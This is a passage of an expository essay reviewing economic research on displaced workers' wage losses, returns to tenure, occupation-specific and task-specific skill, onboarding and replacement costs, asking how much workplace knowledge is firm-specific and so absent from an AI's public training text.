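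Pay level may be another part of the explanation. Helm, Kügler and Schönberg (2022), in *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing*, studied German men who lost manufacturing jobs between 1988 and 2007. Six years after the layoff, the loss of employer premiums explained nearly 80% of the wage loss among men with low general pay levels and 25% among those with high ones. Low-paid men often moved to shops, hotels or warehouses, where premiums are low. High-paid men mostly found other employers with good premiums but lost more of their match effect. In the 2023 version of the study, Helm and colleagues suggest that the Washington results differ because the workers in that sample were more highly skilled. The 25% is close to the American figures, but 58% of the displaced workers in the main Washington sample had no education beyond high school, so skill can hardly be the full explanation.

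Lachowska and colleagues checked whether their choice of sample or equations explained the difference from Germany, and concluded that it did not. They speculate that because Germany relies more on formal occupational training, less of a worker's value there may be tied to one particular job. If they are right, how much knowledge is specific to a firm depends partly on how a country trains people. An American account manager might learn at her desk what a German one learned at a vocational school, and a new employer would find it harder to tell that the American knew it.

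Raposo, Portugal and Carneiro, in *The Sources of the Wage Losses of Displaced Workers*, examined firm closures in Portugal and included job titles as a separate category. Moving to a lower-paying title explained 37% of the fall in monthly wages, the employer 31% and the match 32%. The Washington split has no category for titles, so a head of department who became an ordinary member of staff elsewhere might appear in it to have lost a good match.

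### A model with firm-specific skill built in

Studies that split pay only into worker, employer and match effects don't estimate firm-specific skill separately. Helm and colleagues do, by adding the pay growth that comes with time at an employer and time in an occupation to the standard method. Just after layoffs in German manufacturing, lost firm and occupation skills explained nearly 40% of the wage loss, and lost employer pay premiums explained about 50%. The skills share then shrank as people learned their new jobs. After six years, premiums and skills of all kinds together explained 83% of the wage loss, including about 20 percentage points from general experience that people had missed while out of work. If premiums still explained about half of the loss, only about 13% was left for firm and occupation skills.

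In *Job Ladder, Human Capital, and the Cost of Job Loss*, Audoly, De Pace and Fella (2022) built a simulated labour market in which they assumed that firm-specific skill exists. They adjusted its settings until it reproduced patterns in German social security records, such as how wages rise with time in a job and how often people switch employers at each length of tenure.

Each simulated worker has general skill and firm-specific skill. Her general skill may rise by one step in each period of work and fall by one in each period of unemployment. Her firm-specific skill also rises in steps, but returns to the lowest level whenever she changes employer. Firms differ in productivity. Job offers arrive at random, and she moves when a better firm makes one, so over the years she tends to move towards productive firms whose jobs last longer. When she is laid off, she loses that progress and all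 her firm-specific skill. Her general skill may decline while she is unemployed, and she is likely to accept a less secure job, which makes another layoff more likely.

Audoly and colleagues added up the wages that workers lose in the years after being displaced. They attribute about 50% of the total to working for less productive employers and about 30% to lost firm-specific skill, which leaves about 20% for general skill. Their estimates range from 48% to 56% for the employer and from 28% to 37% for firm-specific skill. The economist Gregor Jarosch had used the same German records and attributed about 70% to losing a productive and secure job, but his model left out firm-specific skill and so could not attribute any of the loss to it.

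Audoly and colleagues acknowledge that they left out one plausible cause. A worker and an employer may take time to discover how well they suit each other. Good matches last longer than bad ones, so people with long tenure earn more and leave less often, even if they have learned nothing useful about the firm. The researchers say it is "notoriously difficult" to distinguish this from a real rise in productivity using records of wages and job lengths. Some of their 30% may therefore reflect good fit.

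The estimates differ in what they divide as well as in how they divide it:

| Study | Workers | Loss | Lost employer premium | Lost match or specific skill | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lachowska and colleagues | Washington State, displaced 2008–2010 | Hourly wage, after five years | 17% | 57% match | 26% direct effect, including skill built up with tenure |
| Moore and Scott-Clayton | Ohio, 2000s | Earnings, after four years | 16–24% | No separate figure | 76–84% |
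| Schmieder and colleagues | West German men | Daily wage, short term | About 75% | No separate figure | About 25% |
| *Explaining Wage Losses After Job Displacement* | Germany, small and large employers | Wage | "To a large extent" | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Helm and colleagues | German men in manufacturing | Wage, just after layoff | About 50% | Nearly 40% firm and occupation skill | About 10%, including general skill and match |
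| Raposo and colleagues | Portugal, firm closures | Monthly wage | 31% | 32% match | 37% job title |
| Audoly and colleagues | Model fitted to German records | Wages added up over time | About 50% (less productive employer) | About 30% firm-specific skill | About 20% general skill |

The share of the loss explained by lost premiums can differ considerably between earnings and hourly wages. In Washington, lost premiums explained 17% of the fall in hourly wages but 9% of the fall in earnings, because part of the earnings loss came from reduced hours, which lost premiums explained almost none of. Moore and Scott-Clayton's 16% to 24% refers to earnings, so it is not as close to Washington's 17% as it looks.

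### Is a lost match lost knowledge?

A match effect measures pay, whatever the reason for it, so the 57% in Washington can't simply be read as the value of knowing one's employer. Four account managers at the advertising agency might each earn 10% more than their general level and the agency's premium would predict. The first knows the furniture chain's habits better than anyone. The second knows no more than her colleagues, but her temperament suits the agency's many nervous clients. The third joined when the agency was desperate for staff and has kept her generous salary ever since. The fourth got a raise after a rival offered her a job. If the agency closes, all four may lose the 10%, although only the first was earning it for what she knew.

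The bargaining rule in Audoly and colleagues' model can be applied to the fourth manager. Suppose that she and the agency together gain $100,000 from continuing to work together rather than parting, and that she and the rival would together gain $60,000. She stays at the agency, but the rival's offer lets her demand the full $60,000 plus a share of the remaining $40,000. If that share is 30%, she gets $72,000. Then the agency closes, and a third firm hires her. Even if she and the new firm also gain $100,000 together, she has no competing offer, so she gets only 30%, or $30,000. She has lost more than half of her gain, although she is just as productive as before. Audoly and colleagues' three-way split does not show this loss separately.

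*The Collapse of Human Capital Ladders in Recessions* (2026) estimates what people gain from experience at different classes of firm. It lists outside offers and bargaining, match effects, changes in a firm's productivity, and seniority pay among the things that make such estimates hard to interpret.

The way Lachowska and colleagues calculate match effects is another reason for caution. They treat a match effect as constant throughout a job, whereas a newcomer's knowledge of the firm grows. They also remove the average pay growth that comes with time in the job before they calculate it. Knowledge that everyone picks up over the years should therefore be counted in the 26%, alongside seniority pay and stigma, and not in the 57%.

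This separation isn't perfect, though. The wage records begin in 2002, and someone who joined her employer in 1990 had probably done most of her learning by then. Her pay would look high and steady, which could be mistaken for the effect of a good match. The method also removes only the average growth, so if a worker learned far more than most, the extra growth would be counted in her match effect. When Lachowska and colleagues repeated the calculation without removing the effect of tenure, the results were very similar.

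They favour good fit as the explanation. People who stay in a job for six years or more tend to do so because it suits them unusually well. After a layoff they have to search for another job like it, and five years may not be enough to find one, particularly after a deep recession. This can explain why the lost match effects did not recover. If those effects were mainly knowledge, we would expect them to recover, since a capable account manager who joins a new agency should know most of its clients' habits long before her fifth year.

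Employer premiums raise the opposite problem, because they may include some pay for firm-specific knowledge. If everyone at a complicated firm has to learn its unusual systems, and the firm shares the return with all of them, their higher pay will look like a premium. Schmieder and colleagues find that premiums tend to be higher where output per worker is higher, and take this as support for the view that firms share their profits. But output per worker would also be high at a firm whose workers have valuable know-how. However, displaced German workers who joined employers with higher premiums were already earning more within about three years, which would be rather quick if the premium were mainly a reward for knowledge that takes years to acquire.

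The part of the loss that fades as people learn their new jobs is a better place to look for knowledge. In Washington, the direct effect shrank from about 8 or 9 log points two years after the layoff to about 3 after five years. The shrinking share for specific skills in Helm and colleagues' study is consistent with this. Stigma presumably fades too, but Lachowska and colleagues provide a rough check on whether it explains the direct effect. People who changed employers outside a mass layoff also lost 4 to 5 log points to the direct effect. Most of them probably faced little stigma, so starting again seems to lower pay in itself. However, they had often spent less time in their old jobs and so had less to lose.

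Displaced workers' pay seems to depend more on time out of work than one would expect if knowledge were the main thing they lost. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, found that workers who had little or no joblessness after a mass layoff suffered no earnings loss on average, even though they too had left their knowledge of the old firm behind. In Schmieder and colleagues' German data, those who found a job immediately lost about 5 log points in wages, and most of that loss disappeared over time. People who find work quickly may be more capable than others, or may have moved to better employers whose pay premiums made up for what they lost. The zero average suggests that losing knowledge of the old firm need not reduce a worker's pay much, though it doesn't prove that the knowledge was worthless.

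Pay losses after a layoff are larger in recessions, even though a worker's knowledge of her employer doesn't change with the national unemployment rate. Schmieder and colleagues found that the earnings lost soon after a layoff rose from about 13% at the peak of the business cycle to 25% at the bottom. Longer unemployment explains part of that increase, but wages follow the same pattern. The average fall in wages was about 7%, and a two-point rise in the unemployment rate increased it to around 13%. Workers moving to employers that pay similar workers less explained about half of this increase, while changes in who lost their jobs explained almost none of it.

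The losses also vary widely between workers. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) compared each worker who lost a job when a West German workplace closed between 2000 and 2005 with a weighted mix of workers in the same occupation and broad industry whose earnings had followed almost the same path beforehand. The most common outcome was a loss of only about three months' former earnings over five years. Nearly a quarter of the displaced workers earned more than their comparison, and a fairly small group with catastrophic losses accounted for most of the average loss. Even workers of the same age, sex and education who had left the same firm could fare very differently. Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, likewise found that losses varied as much among people of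 similar age and schooling as between such groups.

Colleagues who worked side by side for years should know roughly similar amounts about their firm. If that knowledge explained most of the loss, their pay losses should have been more alike than they were. A few of them, like Marshall's head clerk, may have known far more than the rest. But Hanushek and colleagues found that workers whose pay recovered had changed employer and occupation promptly, while those whose pay did not recover kept changing employers, occupations and towns for years. The difference in their losses seems to reflect how their search for work went more than what they had known.

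By the most defensible estimates, displaced workers lose firm-specific skill worth a few percent of their pay. In Audoly and colleagues' model, wages fall by a little over 10%, and the 30% of that fall attributed to lost skill is about 3% of pay. Based on Helm and colleagues' figures, the loss is around 4% just after the layoff, for firm and occupation skills together. The direct effect in Washington was also about 3% after five years, and some of that was probably stigma or seniority pay. The estimate is much higher only if the whole match effect counts as knowledge, which would raise the Washington figure to about 9%. All these figures leave out the employer's share of the return, as Becker's theory implies.

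## How much belongs to the firm and how much to the occupation

Displaced workers' pay losses suggest how much their knowledge was worth, but not how many people outside the firm knew the same things. That number matters a great deal for an AI trained on public text. People at hundreds of agencies have found that a sudden jump in sales can mean a broken tracker, and some have complained about it on a forum or put it in a training course, so the AI's training data probably includes it. But the argument about the furniture chain's outlet shop may not be recorded anywhere outside the agency.

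Economists try to separate knowledge shared across an occupation from knowledge specific to one firm by asking whether pay grows because people stay with one employer or because they stay in one line of work.

### Pay that grows with tenure

Theodoropoulos and Singleton (2026), in *Returns to Tenure*, review 47 studies of how pay grows with time at one employer. Most of this research starts from an equation like

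ln wᵢₜ = α + f(Tenureᵢₜ) + g(Experienceᵢₜ) + uᵢₜ,

where wᵢₜ is the wage of worker *i* in year *t*, tenure is her time with her present employer, experience is all her time in work, and uᵢₜ covers everything else. The function *f* is the return to tenure, meaning what another year with the same employer adds to her pay beyond what another year of work anywhere would add.

As long as a worker stays at one firm, her tenure and experience both rise by one year each year, so researchers cannot tell from her raises alone how much each contributes. They have to compare her with people who change jobs. In 1991 the economist Robert Topel first measured how fast pay grew within jobs, which gives the two effects added together. He then compared the starting pay of new hires, who have no tenure but differ in experience, to get the effect of experience alone. If pay grows by 5% a year within jobs and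 each year of experience raises starting pay by 3%, the remaining 2% is the return to tenure. Topel estimated that ten years of tenure raised American men's pay by 28%.

A bigger difficulty, which Audoly and colleagues also faced, is that good matches tend to pay more and last longer. Suppose two designers never get a raise. One earns $33 an hour in a job that suits her and stays for ten years. The other earns $30 in a job that doesn't suit her and leaves after a year. A survey of their workplaces would show long-serving staff earning 10% more than new ones, although nobody's pay has grown.

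Joseph Altonji and Robert Shakotko proposed a way around this in 1987. Suppose researchers observe a worker after one, three and five years in a job. Her average tenure is three years, and her deviations from it are −2, 0 and +2. If the quality of the match stays the same throughout the job, it cannot be correlated with those deviations, so Altonji and Shakotko used only the deviations to estimate the return to tenure. They estimated a return of 2.7% after ten years, or 6.6% after correcting for people finding better matches as their careers go on, compared with 30% from a simple comparison. They used the same American household survey as Topel, over nearly the same years. When Altonji and Nicolas Williams applied both methods to later years of that survey, they got 9% to 11%.

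Theodoropoulos and Singleton say that estimates of the ten-year return range from close to zero to nearly 30%, though their table includes some higher ones, such as about 50% from one elaborate American model. Many of the estimates they plot for selected countries fall between 0% and 5%. They also ran the main methods on one set of British payroll records, covering 154,199 full-time jobs in private companies between 2005 and 2020. Altonji and Shakotko's method gave a return of 6.5 log points after ten years. Another common method, which removes everything constant about each pairing of worker and employer, gave a return that they could not distinguish from zero for nearly the first 20 years with an employer. Because the data were the same, the difference between these results must come from the methods' assumptions.

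Estimates can also understate the value of tenure. When a firm has a good year, it may raise everyone's pay and hire more people at the same time, so pay is high just when average tenure is low. Researchers can correct for this by comparing people who work for the same firm in the same year. Theodoropoulos and Singleton report that Snell and colleagues found this raised estimated returns by 20% to 40% in Germany and Portugal, and that a study of large British employers found an increase of about 20%, nearly all of it from bonuses and other incentive pay. These are percentages of the estimate, so a return of 10% would become 12% to 14%. The correction is worth making, but it is too small to close the gap between Altonji and Shakotko's estimate and Topel's.

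Even a perfect estimate of the return to tenure would not measure firm-specific skill. Theodoropoulos and Singleton warn that tenure coefficients "should not be interpreted mechanically" as measures of it. Seniority pay and rivals' offers, which also made the figures for displaced workers hard to interpret, raise pay with tenure too. A low return does not prove that staff learned little, either, because an employer with few competitors for its workers can keep most of the value of their knowledge. In a Danish survey by Caplin and colleagues, managers reported that productivity grows faster with tenure than wages do, as Becker's theory of shared training costs predicts.

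### Changing employer without changing job

Much of the apparent return to tenure with an employer disappears when researchers also count years in an industry or occupation. Daniel Parent's *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* puts Topel's estimate of that return at about 25% net over ten years, and finds that it almost vanishes once industry experience is included, although this varies between occupations. Kambourov and Manovskii's *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital* (2009) finds that five years in an occupation are associated with 12% to 20% higher pay, and that once occupational experience is counted, time with an employer or in an industry matters relatively little. Good fit between worker and occupation could inflate this figure too.

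The British evidence is less consistent. Two studies in Theodoropoulos and Singleton's table used data on men from the same household survey over the same decade. Accounting for industry and occupation lowered the return to ten years of tenure only from 6.4% to a little over 5% in one study, but to almost nothing in the other.

Unreliable occupation codes are part of the trouble. *Job changes and the return to skills and tenure* (Ritter, 2016) used a survey of American graduates that coded 31% of those who had kept the same employer and type of job as having changed occupation. Such errors tend to understate the value of time in an occupation and overstate the value of time with an employer.

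Ritter relied instead on the graduates' own answers. The survey had asked 13,686 full-time workers whether they had changed employer, type of job or both between 2010 and 2013. Leaving a job of five years for a different type of job at another employer cost men about 12% of their salary and women 17%. Changing employer but staying in the same type of job cost men about nothing and women 3%. These losses are relative to people who made the same kind of move but had little tenure. Many of those who moved still got a raise, but a smaller one than they would have got with less tenure.

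Ritter's estimates imply that men laid off from a job they had held for five years lost about 7% of their pay if they found a similar job and 18% if they did not. More than a third of the larger loss therefore came with the change of employer alone. These men had to take what they could find, and their results make Ritter's conclusion that tenure with an employer has minimal value in itself look too strong. The numbers are rough, because only 247 laid-off men found similar jobs and 115 found different ones, and the 7% could include seniority pay as well as the value of firm-specific knowledge. Laid-off women lost almost nothing in similar jobs, but there were even fewer of them.

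### Skill that carries over to other work

Workers can also take skills from one occupation to another. A carpenter can use most of what he knows as a cabinet maker but very little as a baker. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, call such skills task-specific and measure how much they transfer.

They took surveys in which German employees reported which of 19 tasks they did at work, such as repairing, negotiating or teaching. For each of 64 occupations, they worked out the share of workers doing each task, and then calculated the distance between every two occupations as

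1 − Σⱼ qⱼₒqⱼₚ / √(Σⱼ qⱼₒ² · Σⱼ qⱼₚ²),

where qⱼₒ is the share of workers in occupation *o* who do task *j*, and qⱼₚ is the share in occupation *p*. The distance is 0 if workers in both occupations do the same tasks in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no tasks in common. Paper processors and printers came out closest, at 0.002. Bankers and unskilled construction workers were furthest apart. Gathmann and Schönberg then used these distances to discount people's past experience. Someone who spends ten years in one occupation and moves halfway along the scale arrives with five years of task experience.

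Among German men with degrees, learning raised wages by about 36% over the first ten years. Gathmann and Schönberg attribute 40% of that growth to task-specific skill, 46% to general experience and only 14% to skill tied to a single occupation. Their published version (2010) gives a maximum of 52% for the task-specific share. They also calculated that a graduate who lost his job after ten years in his occupation would lose 12.3% of his wage if he moved to one of the most similar occupations and 30.1% if he moved to one of the most distant.

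The equation has no term for time with an employer, so it cannot separate the firm's share from the occupation's. But it does suggest that an AI developer who wants examples of a skill can also look outside the occupation that needs it. Someone who negotiates advertising contracts probably does much the same thing as someone who negotiates office leases.

Hoeck (2024), in *Firms, Productivity, and Returns to Tenure*, used Danish records for 2010 to 2019 and found that workers with three or more years at a firm earned on average about 7.5 log points more than newcomers, after allowing for fixed differences between workers. The gap was close to 15 log points at the most productive tenth of firms and under 5 at the least productive tenth.

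To see how much of this people take with them, Hoeck added a term for the previous employer to the standard split of pay into worker and employer effects:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + ψⱼₖ + λₕₗ + βxᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here yᵢₜ is the logarithm of the hourly wage, αᵢ is the worker effect, and xᵢₜ covers age, education and the year. The term ψⱼₖ is what firm *j* pays people in tenure group *k*, and λₕₗ is the lasting effect of having left firm *h* after reaching tenure group *l*. If three years at one firm raise pay by 10 points more than three years at another, people who later leave the first firm earn about 3.4 points more in their next job, so about a third of the extra gain is portable. This can't be mainly because people use one job to bargain for the next, since about 30% of the extra gain still carried over when they had been unemployed in between.

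The portable share was the same whether or not people changed occupation, which seems to conflict with the view that most skill belongs to occupations. Both may be true, though, because Hoeck's one-third figure comes from comparing firms. It reflects how much more people learn at some firms than at others, so it would not include skill that everyone in an occupation picks up at about the same rate wherever they work.

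Hoeck finds suggestive evidence that the two thirds people leave behind mostly reflects workers and firms finding out how well they suit each other. When firms shrank, newcomers' departures rose relative to veterans' by less at firms where pay grew most with tenure. If the two thirds were firm-specific skill, the opposite should have happened, because a firm in trouble would have good reason to keep its veterans and let newcomers go, especially where veterans had learned the most. On this reading, firm-specific knowledge would account for only some of the 5 points (two thirds of 7.5) that people leave behind.

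The occupation's share therefore looks larger than the firm's. Five years in an occupation may be worth 12% to 20% of pay in the United States, while most careful estimates for ten years with one employer are below 10%, and some of that gain comes from things other than knowledge. Still, the British studies and Ritter's evidence on laid-off men suggest that the firm's share is above zero.

### A rare mixture of ordinary skills

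The economist Edward Lazear doubted that knowledge unique to one firm could explain large pay gains from staying at that firm. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, complains that economists who teach about such knowledge fall back on clichés like "knowing how to find the restrooms". His example is a small Silicon Valley company whose software helps firms reduce their taxes. Its managers need to know something about tax law, economics and Java programming. Thousands of employers use each of these skills, but hardly any use all three in the same proportions.

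In Lazear's model a worker has two skills, A and B, and firm *i* pays her

yᵢ = λᵢA + (1 − λᵢ)B,

where λᵢ is the weight that the firm puts on skill A. Suppose an analyst at the advertising agency knows statistics and can write. Let each skill be worth what she would earn in a month at a firm that used nothing else, say $6,000 for statistics and $4,000 for writing. The agency has a weight of 0.75 on statistics, so it pays her 0.75 × $6,000 + 0.25 × $4,000 = $5,500. Then she loses her job, and the only firm hiring is a publisher with a weight of 0.25 on statistics. It pays her 0.25 × $6,000 + 0.75 × $4,000 = $4,500.

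She has lost $1,000 a month, or 18% of her pay. In general the loss is (λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B), which here is 0.5 × $2,000. Both firms use both skills, and she still has both, but an economist who saw only her wages might conclude that she had built up $1,000 worth of firm-specific skill. How specific her skills look depends on which other firms are hiring. If a third firm with a weight of 0.7 had also been hiring, she would have earned $5,400 there and lost only $100.

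The model also explains why her skills were lopsided. Suppose she thought she had a 90% chance of staying at the agency, and that other firms on average weight the two skills equally. Another $100 worth of statistics would then raise her expected pay by 0.9 × $75 + 0.1 × $50 = $72.50, compared with $27.50 for another $100 worth of writing, so she studied statistics. When a job seems more secure, a worker has more reason to learn what that employer wants, and so loses more pay if laid off.

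In Lazear's simulations, this produces a return to tenure between a tenth and nine tenths as large as the return to experience. The highest figure comes from an extreme case in which each firm uses only one of the two skills and workers have a 90% chance of staying. Lazear built the model to explain large returns to tenure, so it has less to explain if the true return is nearer 5%. Ritter's graduates fit the model well, since they lost most when the content of their work changed. In the version published later, Lazear (2009) also concludes that firms will pay for training that looks general if no other employer wants the same combination of skills.

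*The Hedgehog's Curse* (Hernandez Martinez, Holter and Pinheiro, 2022) tested a related idea, that displaced workers lose more when their occupation's knowledge is concentrated in a few areas. It used O\*NET, a database that rates how important each of 33 areas of knowledge is to every American occupation. The top three areas make up over a quarter of the total importance for a psychologist and 19% for an education administrator. A one-standard-deviation increase in this concentration added 3 to 4 percentage points a year to American workers' earnings losses and 1.5 to 2 points to Norwegians'. Once the researchers allowed for how many similar occupations there were and how well they paid, the effect disappeared in the United States, much as Lazear's model would suggest, but not in Norway.

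Large pay losses after a layoff are weak evidence that an AI trained on text would lack the worker's knowledge. A psychologist who loses her job, for example, may take a large pay cut because few other jobs use what she knows, even though most of it is in textbooks.

Lazear's start-up has trouble replacing a manager because few people have learned tax law, economics and Java. A language model has read a great deal about all three, so a combination that is rare among people may be ordinary for an AI. But it cannot learn from the tax code or a Java manual how much weight the firm puts on each skill. In Lazear's model everyone at the firm knows these weights, but a real newcomer has to find them out. At the agency, a newcomer has to learn that this client will forgive a plain chart but not a late answer about the television campaign. Knowing the weights is largely knowledge of intent, and it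 may be the part of the job that no other firm's documents cover.

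## What onboarding and replacement costs show

Pay records leave out the employer's share of the return on firm-specific knowledge. That share becomes easier to see when someone leaves and a newcomer has to learn the job. The onboarding cost is the work the firm loses while she gets less done than her predecessor did, plus the time her colleagues lose explaining things.

### Adding up the cost

Let pₜ be the newcomer's output in week *t* as a fraction of an experienced colleague's. Let *w* be the colleague's weekly pay, which stands in for the value of a normal week's output. If other people spend *h* hours teaching, and an hour of their time costs *v*, then

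onboarding cost = Σₜ (1 − pₜ)w + hv,

where the sum runs from the first week until pₜ reaches 1.

Suppose a new account manager at the advertising agency starts at 50% of full productivity and improves evenly to 100% over 26 weeks. Her average shortfall is 25%, which over that period comes to 6.5 weeks' pay. If a colleague also spends three hours a week helping her, that adds 78 hours, or about two working weeks, and brings the total to about 8.5 weeks' pay.

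Lost output depends on the shape of the learning curve as well as its length. If she reached 90% after eight weeks and took the other 18 to gain the last ten points, the loss would be only 3.3 weeks' pay. Her manager could truthfully say that she took six months to learn the job in both cases.

Pay is also an imperfect measure of output. If experienced staff produce more than they earn, as Becker's theory predicts for workers with firm-specific training, the formula understates what the firm loses.

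### What employers report

The most detailed figures come from Switzerland and Germany, where researchers regularly ask firms what they spend on training apprentices and hiring skilled workers. *The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training* (Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues, 2024) uses two surveys from each country. Respondents were usually in charge of training or hiring. German employers estimated how productive a newcomer was at the start and how long she took to catch up, and the researchers assumed steady progress in between. Swiss employers estimated the average shortfall in productivity directly. Both groups also reported how many hours colleagues spent on informal teaching.

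These are the average costs per skilled hire in the later survey from each country, with the last column expressing the total in weeks of average pay for the occupation:

| | Lost output and courses | Colleagues' teaching time | Total in weeks' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss firms with apprentices, 2016 | €9,400 | €3,500 | 10.6 |
| Swiss firms without apprentices, 2016 | €10,100 | €3,900 | 11.0 |
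| German firms with apprentices, 2017–18 | €3,800 | €5,000 | 14.8 |
| German firms without apprentices, 2017–18 | €4,100 | €5,800 | 16.7 |

The table leaves out advertising and interviews, which cost another €1,100 to €2,900 but don't teach anyone the job. Other Swiss estimates are similar. *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, 2018) puts the whole cost of a skilled hire at about 16 weeks' pay, 21% of it for the search, which leaves nearly 13 weeks for onboarding. *The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012) found that hiring cost between 10 and 17 weeks' pay on average, depending on firm size. Costs rose with the number of people a firm was hiring, and one more hire could cost as much as 24 weeks' pay.

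Teaching costs varied widely among German firms with apprentices. The standard deviation was about €8,500, well above the average of €5,000, so a few firms must have spent far more than the rest.

Newcomers seem to catch up fairly quickly. *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* (Muehlemann and Pfeifer, 2013) reports that skilled hires at 1,001 German firms took 3.75 months to become fully productive. The figure was the same in Switzerland and about 3.25 months in California. However, "fully productive" means as productive as the firm's average skilled worker in the same occupation. A survey like this would miss whatever a veteran of 15 years knows beyond that, including most of what made Marshall's head clerk valuable. The answers are also managers' impressions, since few firms measure the output of an individual office worker.

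The split between lost output and teaching time is at best a rough clue to how much of the knowledge is unwritten. Newcomers who can find answers in a manual have less need to interrupt a colleague, but people often ask about things that are in the manual anyway. Among firms with apprentices, teaching makes up 57% of the onboarding cost in Germany but only 27% in Switzerland. German firms are unlikely to write down so much less than Swiss ones, given how similar the two countries' apprenticeship systems are, and the gap is probably due in part to differences between the surveys.

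Aepli and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether firms act as if these costs are real. A firm can avoid much of the cost of onboarding an outsider by training an apprentice, who learns the firm's ways over two to four years. In Switzerland, a 10% rise in hiring costs due to a shortage of skilled workers was associated with about 14% more apprentices. In Germany the relationship was much weaker, and the estimates for the number of apprentices were indistinguishable from zero. The Swiss result could also have another explanation, since a firm that can't find skilled workers may take on apprentices simply because it needs people, regardless of onboarding costs.

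### When a colleague dies

Economists can also infer the cost of replacing a worker from what firms do after losing one. Ordinary departures are a poor guide to this, as they are to displaced workers' losses. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) therefore examines about 34,000 sudden deaths of full-time workers at German firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. It excludes anyone aged 65 or over and anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, and compares each firm with a similar one where nobody died that year.

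When a worker died, firms hired on average only 0.4 extra people in the first year and another 0.3 over the next two. The worker's full-time colleagues earned about €187 more in the first year, a rise of 0.7%, and became slightly more likely to stay. Over five years, the extra pay for everyone who had worked with the person totaled about €4,200, or 13% of that person's annual salary. If outsiders were perfect substitutes for insiders and hiring cost nothing, firms would have replaced the worker at once and nobody else's pay would have changed.

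Some details fit the idea that firms had lost knowledge of their own business. The death of someone who had been at the firm for over ten years raised colleagues' pay for years, whereas the death of someone with one to five years' tenure had no clear effect. The lasting gains went mainly to colleagues in the same broad occupation, who were best placed to take over the work. Firms also hired older and more experienced people than they otherwise would have, which suggests that they were trying to replace as much of the lost skill as they could by hiring. If hiring had been enough, they would have had less reason to raise the pay of existing staff.

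To turn these effects into a replacement cost, Jäger and colleagues used a model in which each worker gets an outside offer at random and stays if her own firm pays more. If offers run from wₘ to w̄, the share of workers who stay at wage *w* is

((w − wₘ)/(w̄ − wₘ))^η,

where η governs how strongly staying depends on pay. Take a firm with ten workers, offers between €25,000 and €35,000, and η equal to 1. At a wage of €33,000, eight of the ten stay on average, and at €33,500 the firm keeps 8.5. The higher wage costs an extra €500 for each of eight people who would have stayed anyway, or €4,000 in all, and it saves the firm from replacing half a person. If a replacement would earn the same wage, the raise makes sense only when replacing a whole person costs more than €8,000.

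When an employee dies, the firm has to hire more people than it otherwise would. In the model, each further hire costs more than the last, so keeping existing staff becomes more valuable and their pay rises. Jäger and colleagues estimated the replacement costs that best reproduce what happened after the deaths. Their estimates range from 65% to 278% of a year's salary. The lowest comes from a version of the model in which part of the extra pay is for longer hours.

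Even 34 weeks is at least twice what Swiss and German employers report for onboarding. Surveys elsewhere give lower figures still, typically about a month's pay for hiring and training together. The estimates differ partly because surveys measure the cost of bringing a newcomer up to the average, while the workers who died had been at their firms for about nine years, and some must have been much better than average or unusually well suited to the job. The estimate from deaths also includes what firms pay to keep the surviving workers. Firms with about 14 employees are a special case too, because one death may remove the only person who knows how to do something.

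The estimates range widely because they depend heavily on the model. Jäger and colleagues consider whether the survivors were simply being promoted, and find that promotions cannot explain everything. But their figures cover every reason why a worker is hard to replace, including a shortage of suitable applicants, so they are a generous upper limit on the value of what the worker knew. The highest estimates make Marshall's guess that losing the head clerk might cost several times his salary look less extreme.

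### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

A more direct way to find out whether performance depends on the organisation is to compare the same person's work in two of them. People who change employers are hard to study because they also gain experience over time. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) avoids this problem by studying heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, many of whom operated at more than one hospital in the same few months. The surgeons were mostly contractors, while the anaesthetists, nurses and technicians around them usually worked for a single hospital.

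The records covered more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations performed by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital. One surgeon's patients had a death rate of 0.7% at the hospital where he did most of his operations and 6.8% at the other. After Huckman and Pisano adjusted for his patients being sicker at the second hospital, the death rate there was still five times as high. They chose him as a striking example, so his results don't show how much a typical surgeon's death rate differs between hospitals.

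Allowing for sicker patients works as follows. From each patient's age, illnesses and other details, statisticians estimate the chance that she will die in hospital. A surgeon's adjusted death rate is then

(actual death rate ÷ expected death rate) × state average.

If 2% of a surgeon's patients die when their condition suggested 4%, and the state average is 3%, the adjusted rate is 1.5%.

Surgeons who do more bypasses tend to have better results. Huckman and Pisano tested whether it matters where they do them. They predicted each patient's chance of death using the patient's condition, the surgeon's and the hospital's adjusted death rates in the previous quarter, and the numbers of bypasses the surgeon had done in that quarter at the same hospital and elsewhere. An increase of one standard deviation in operations at the same hospital lowered the chance of death by 0.34 percentage points,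 almost a fifth of the typical predicted risk of 1.8%. The same increase in operations at other hospitals lowered it by 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Surgeons are among the most highly trained workers, and a bypass is much the same operation everywhere, so general skill can't account for this difference. Huckman and Pisano suggest two explanations. The surgeon and the team may get so used to each other that they hardly need to speak during an operation. Or a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may get its best nurses and anaesthetists. When the researchers controlled for the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypasses, a measure of influence, operations at the same hospital still helped, but their advantage over operations elsewhere became less certain. Surgeons may also send more patients to the hospital where their operations already go well. Using the previous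 quarter's numbers reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

A surgeon takes skill with her when she operates at another hospital. Her overall record across all hospitals was a strong predictor of how her next patients would fare, while the hospital's record added little. But the benefit of recent practice at one hospital did not seem to carry over to another. This effect is modest. Huckman and Pisano calculate that a typical surgeon who did 60% of her operations at one hospital and 40% elsewhere would reduce her patients' death rate from 3% to about 2.7% by doing them all at the first.

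### Maintainers and contractors

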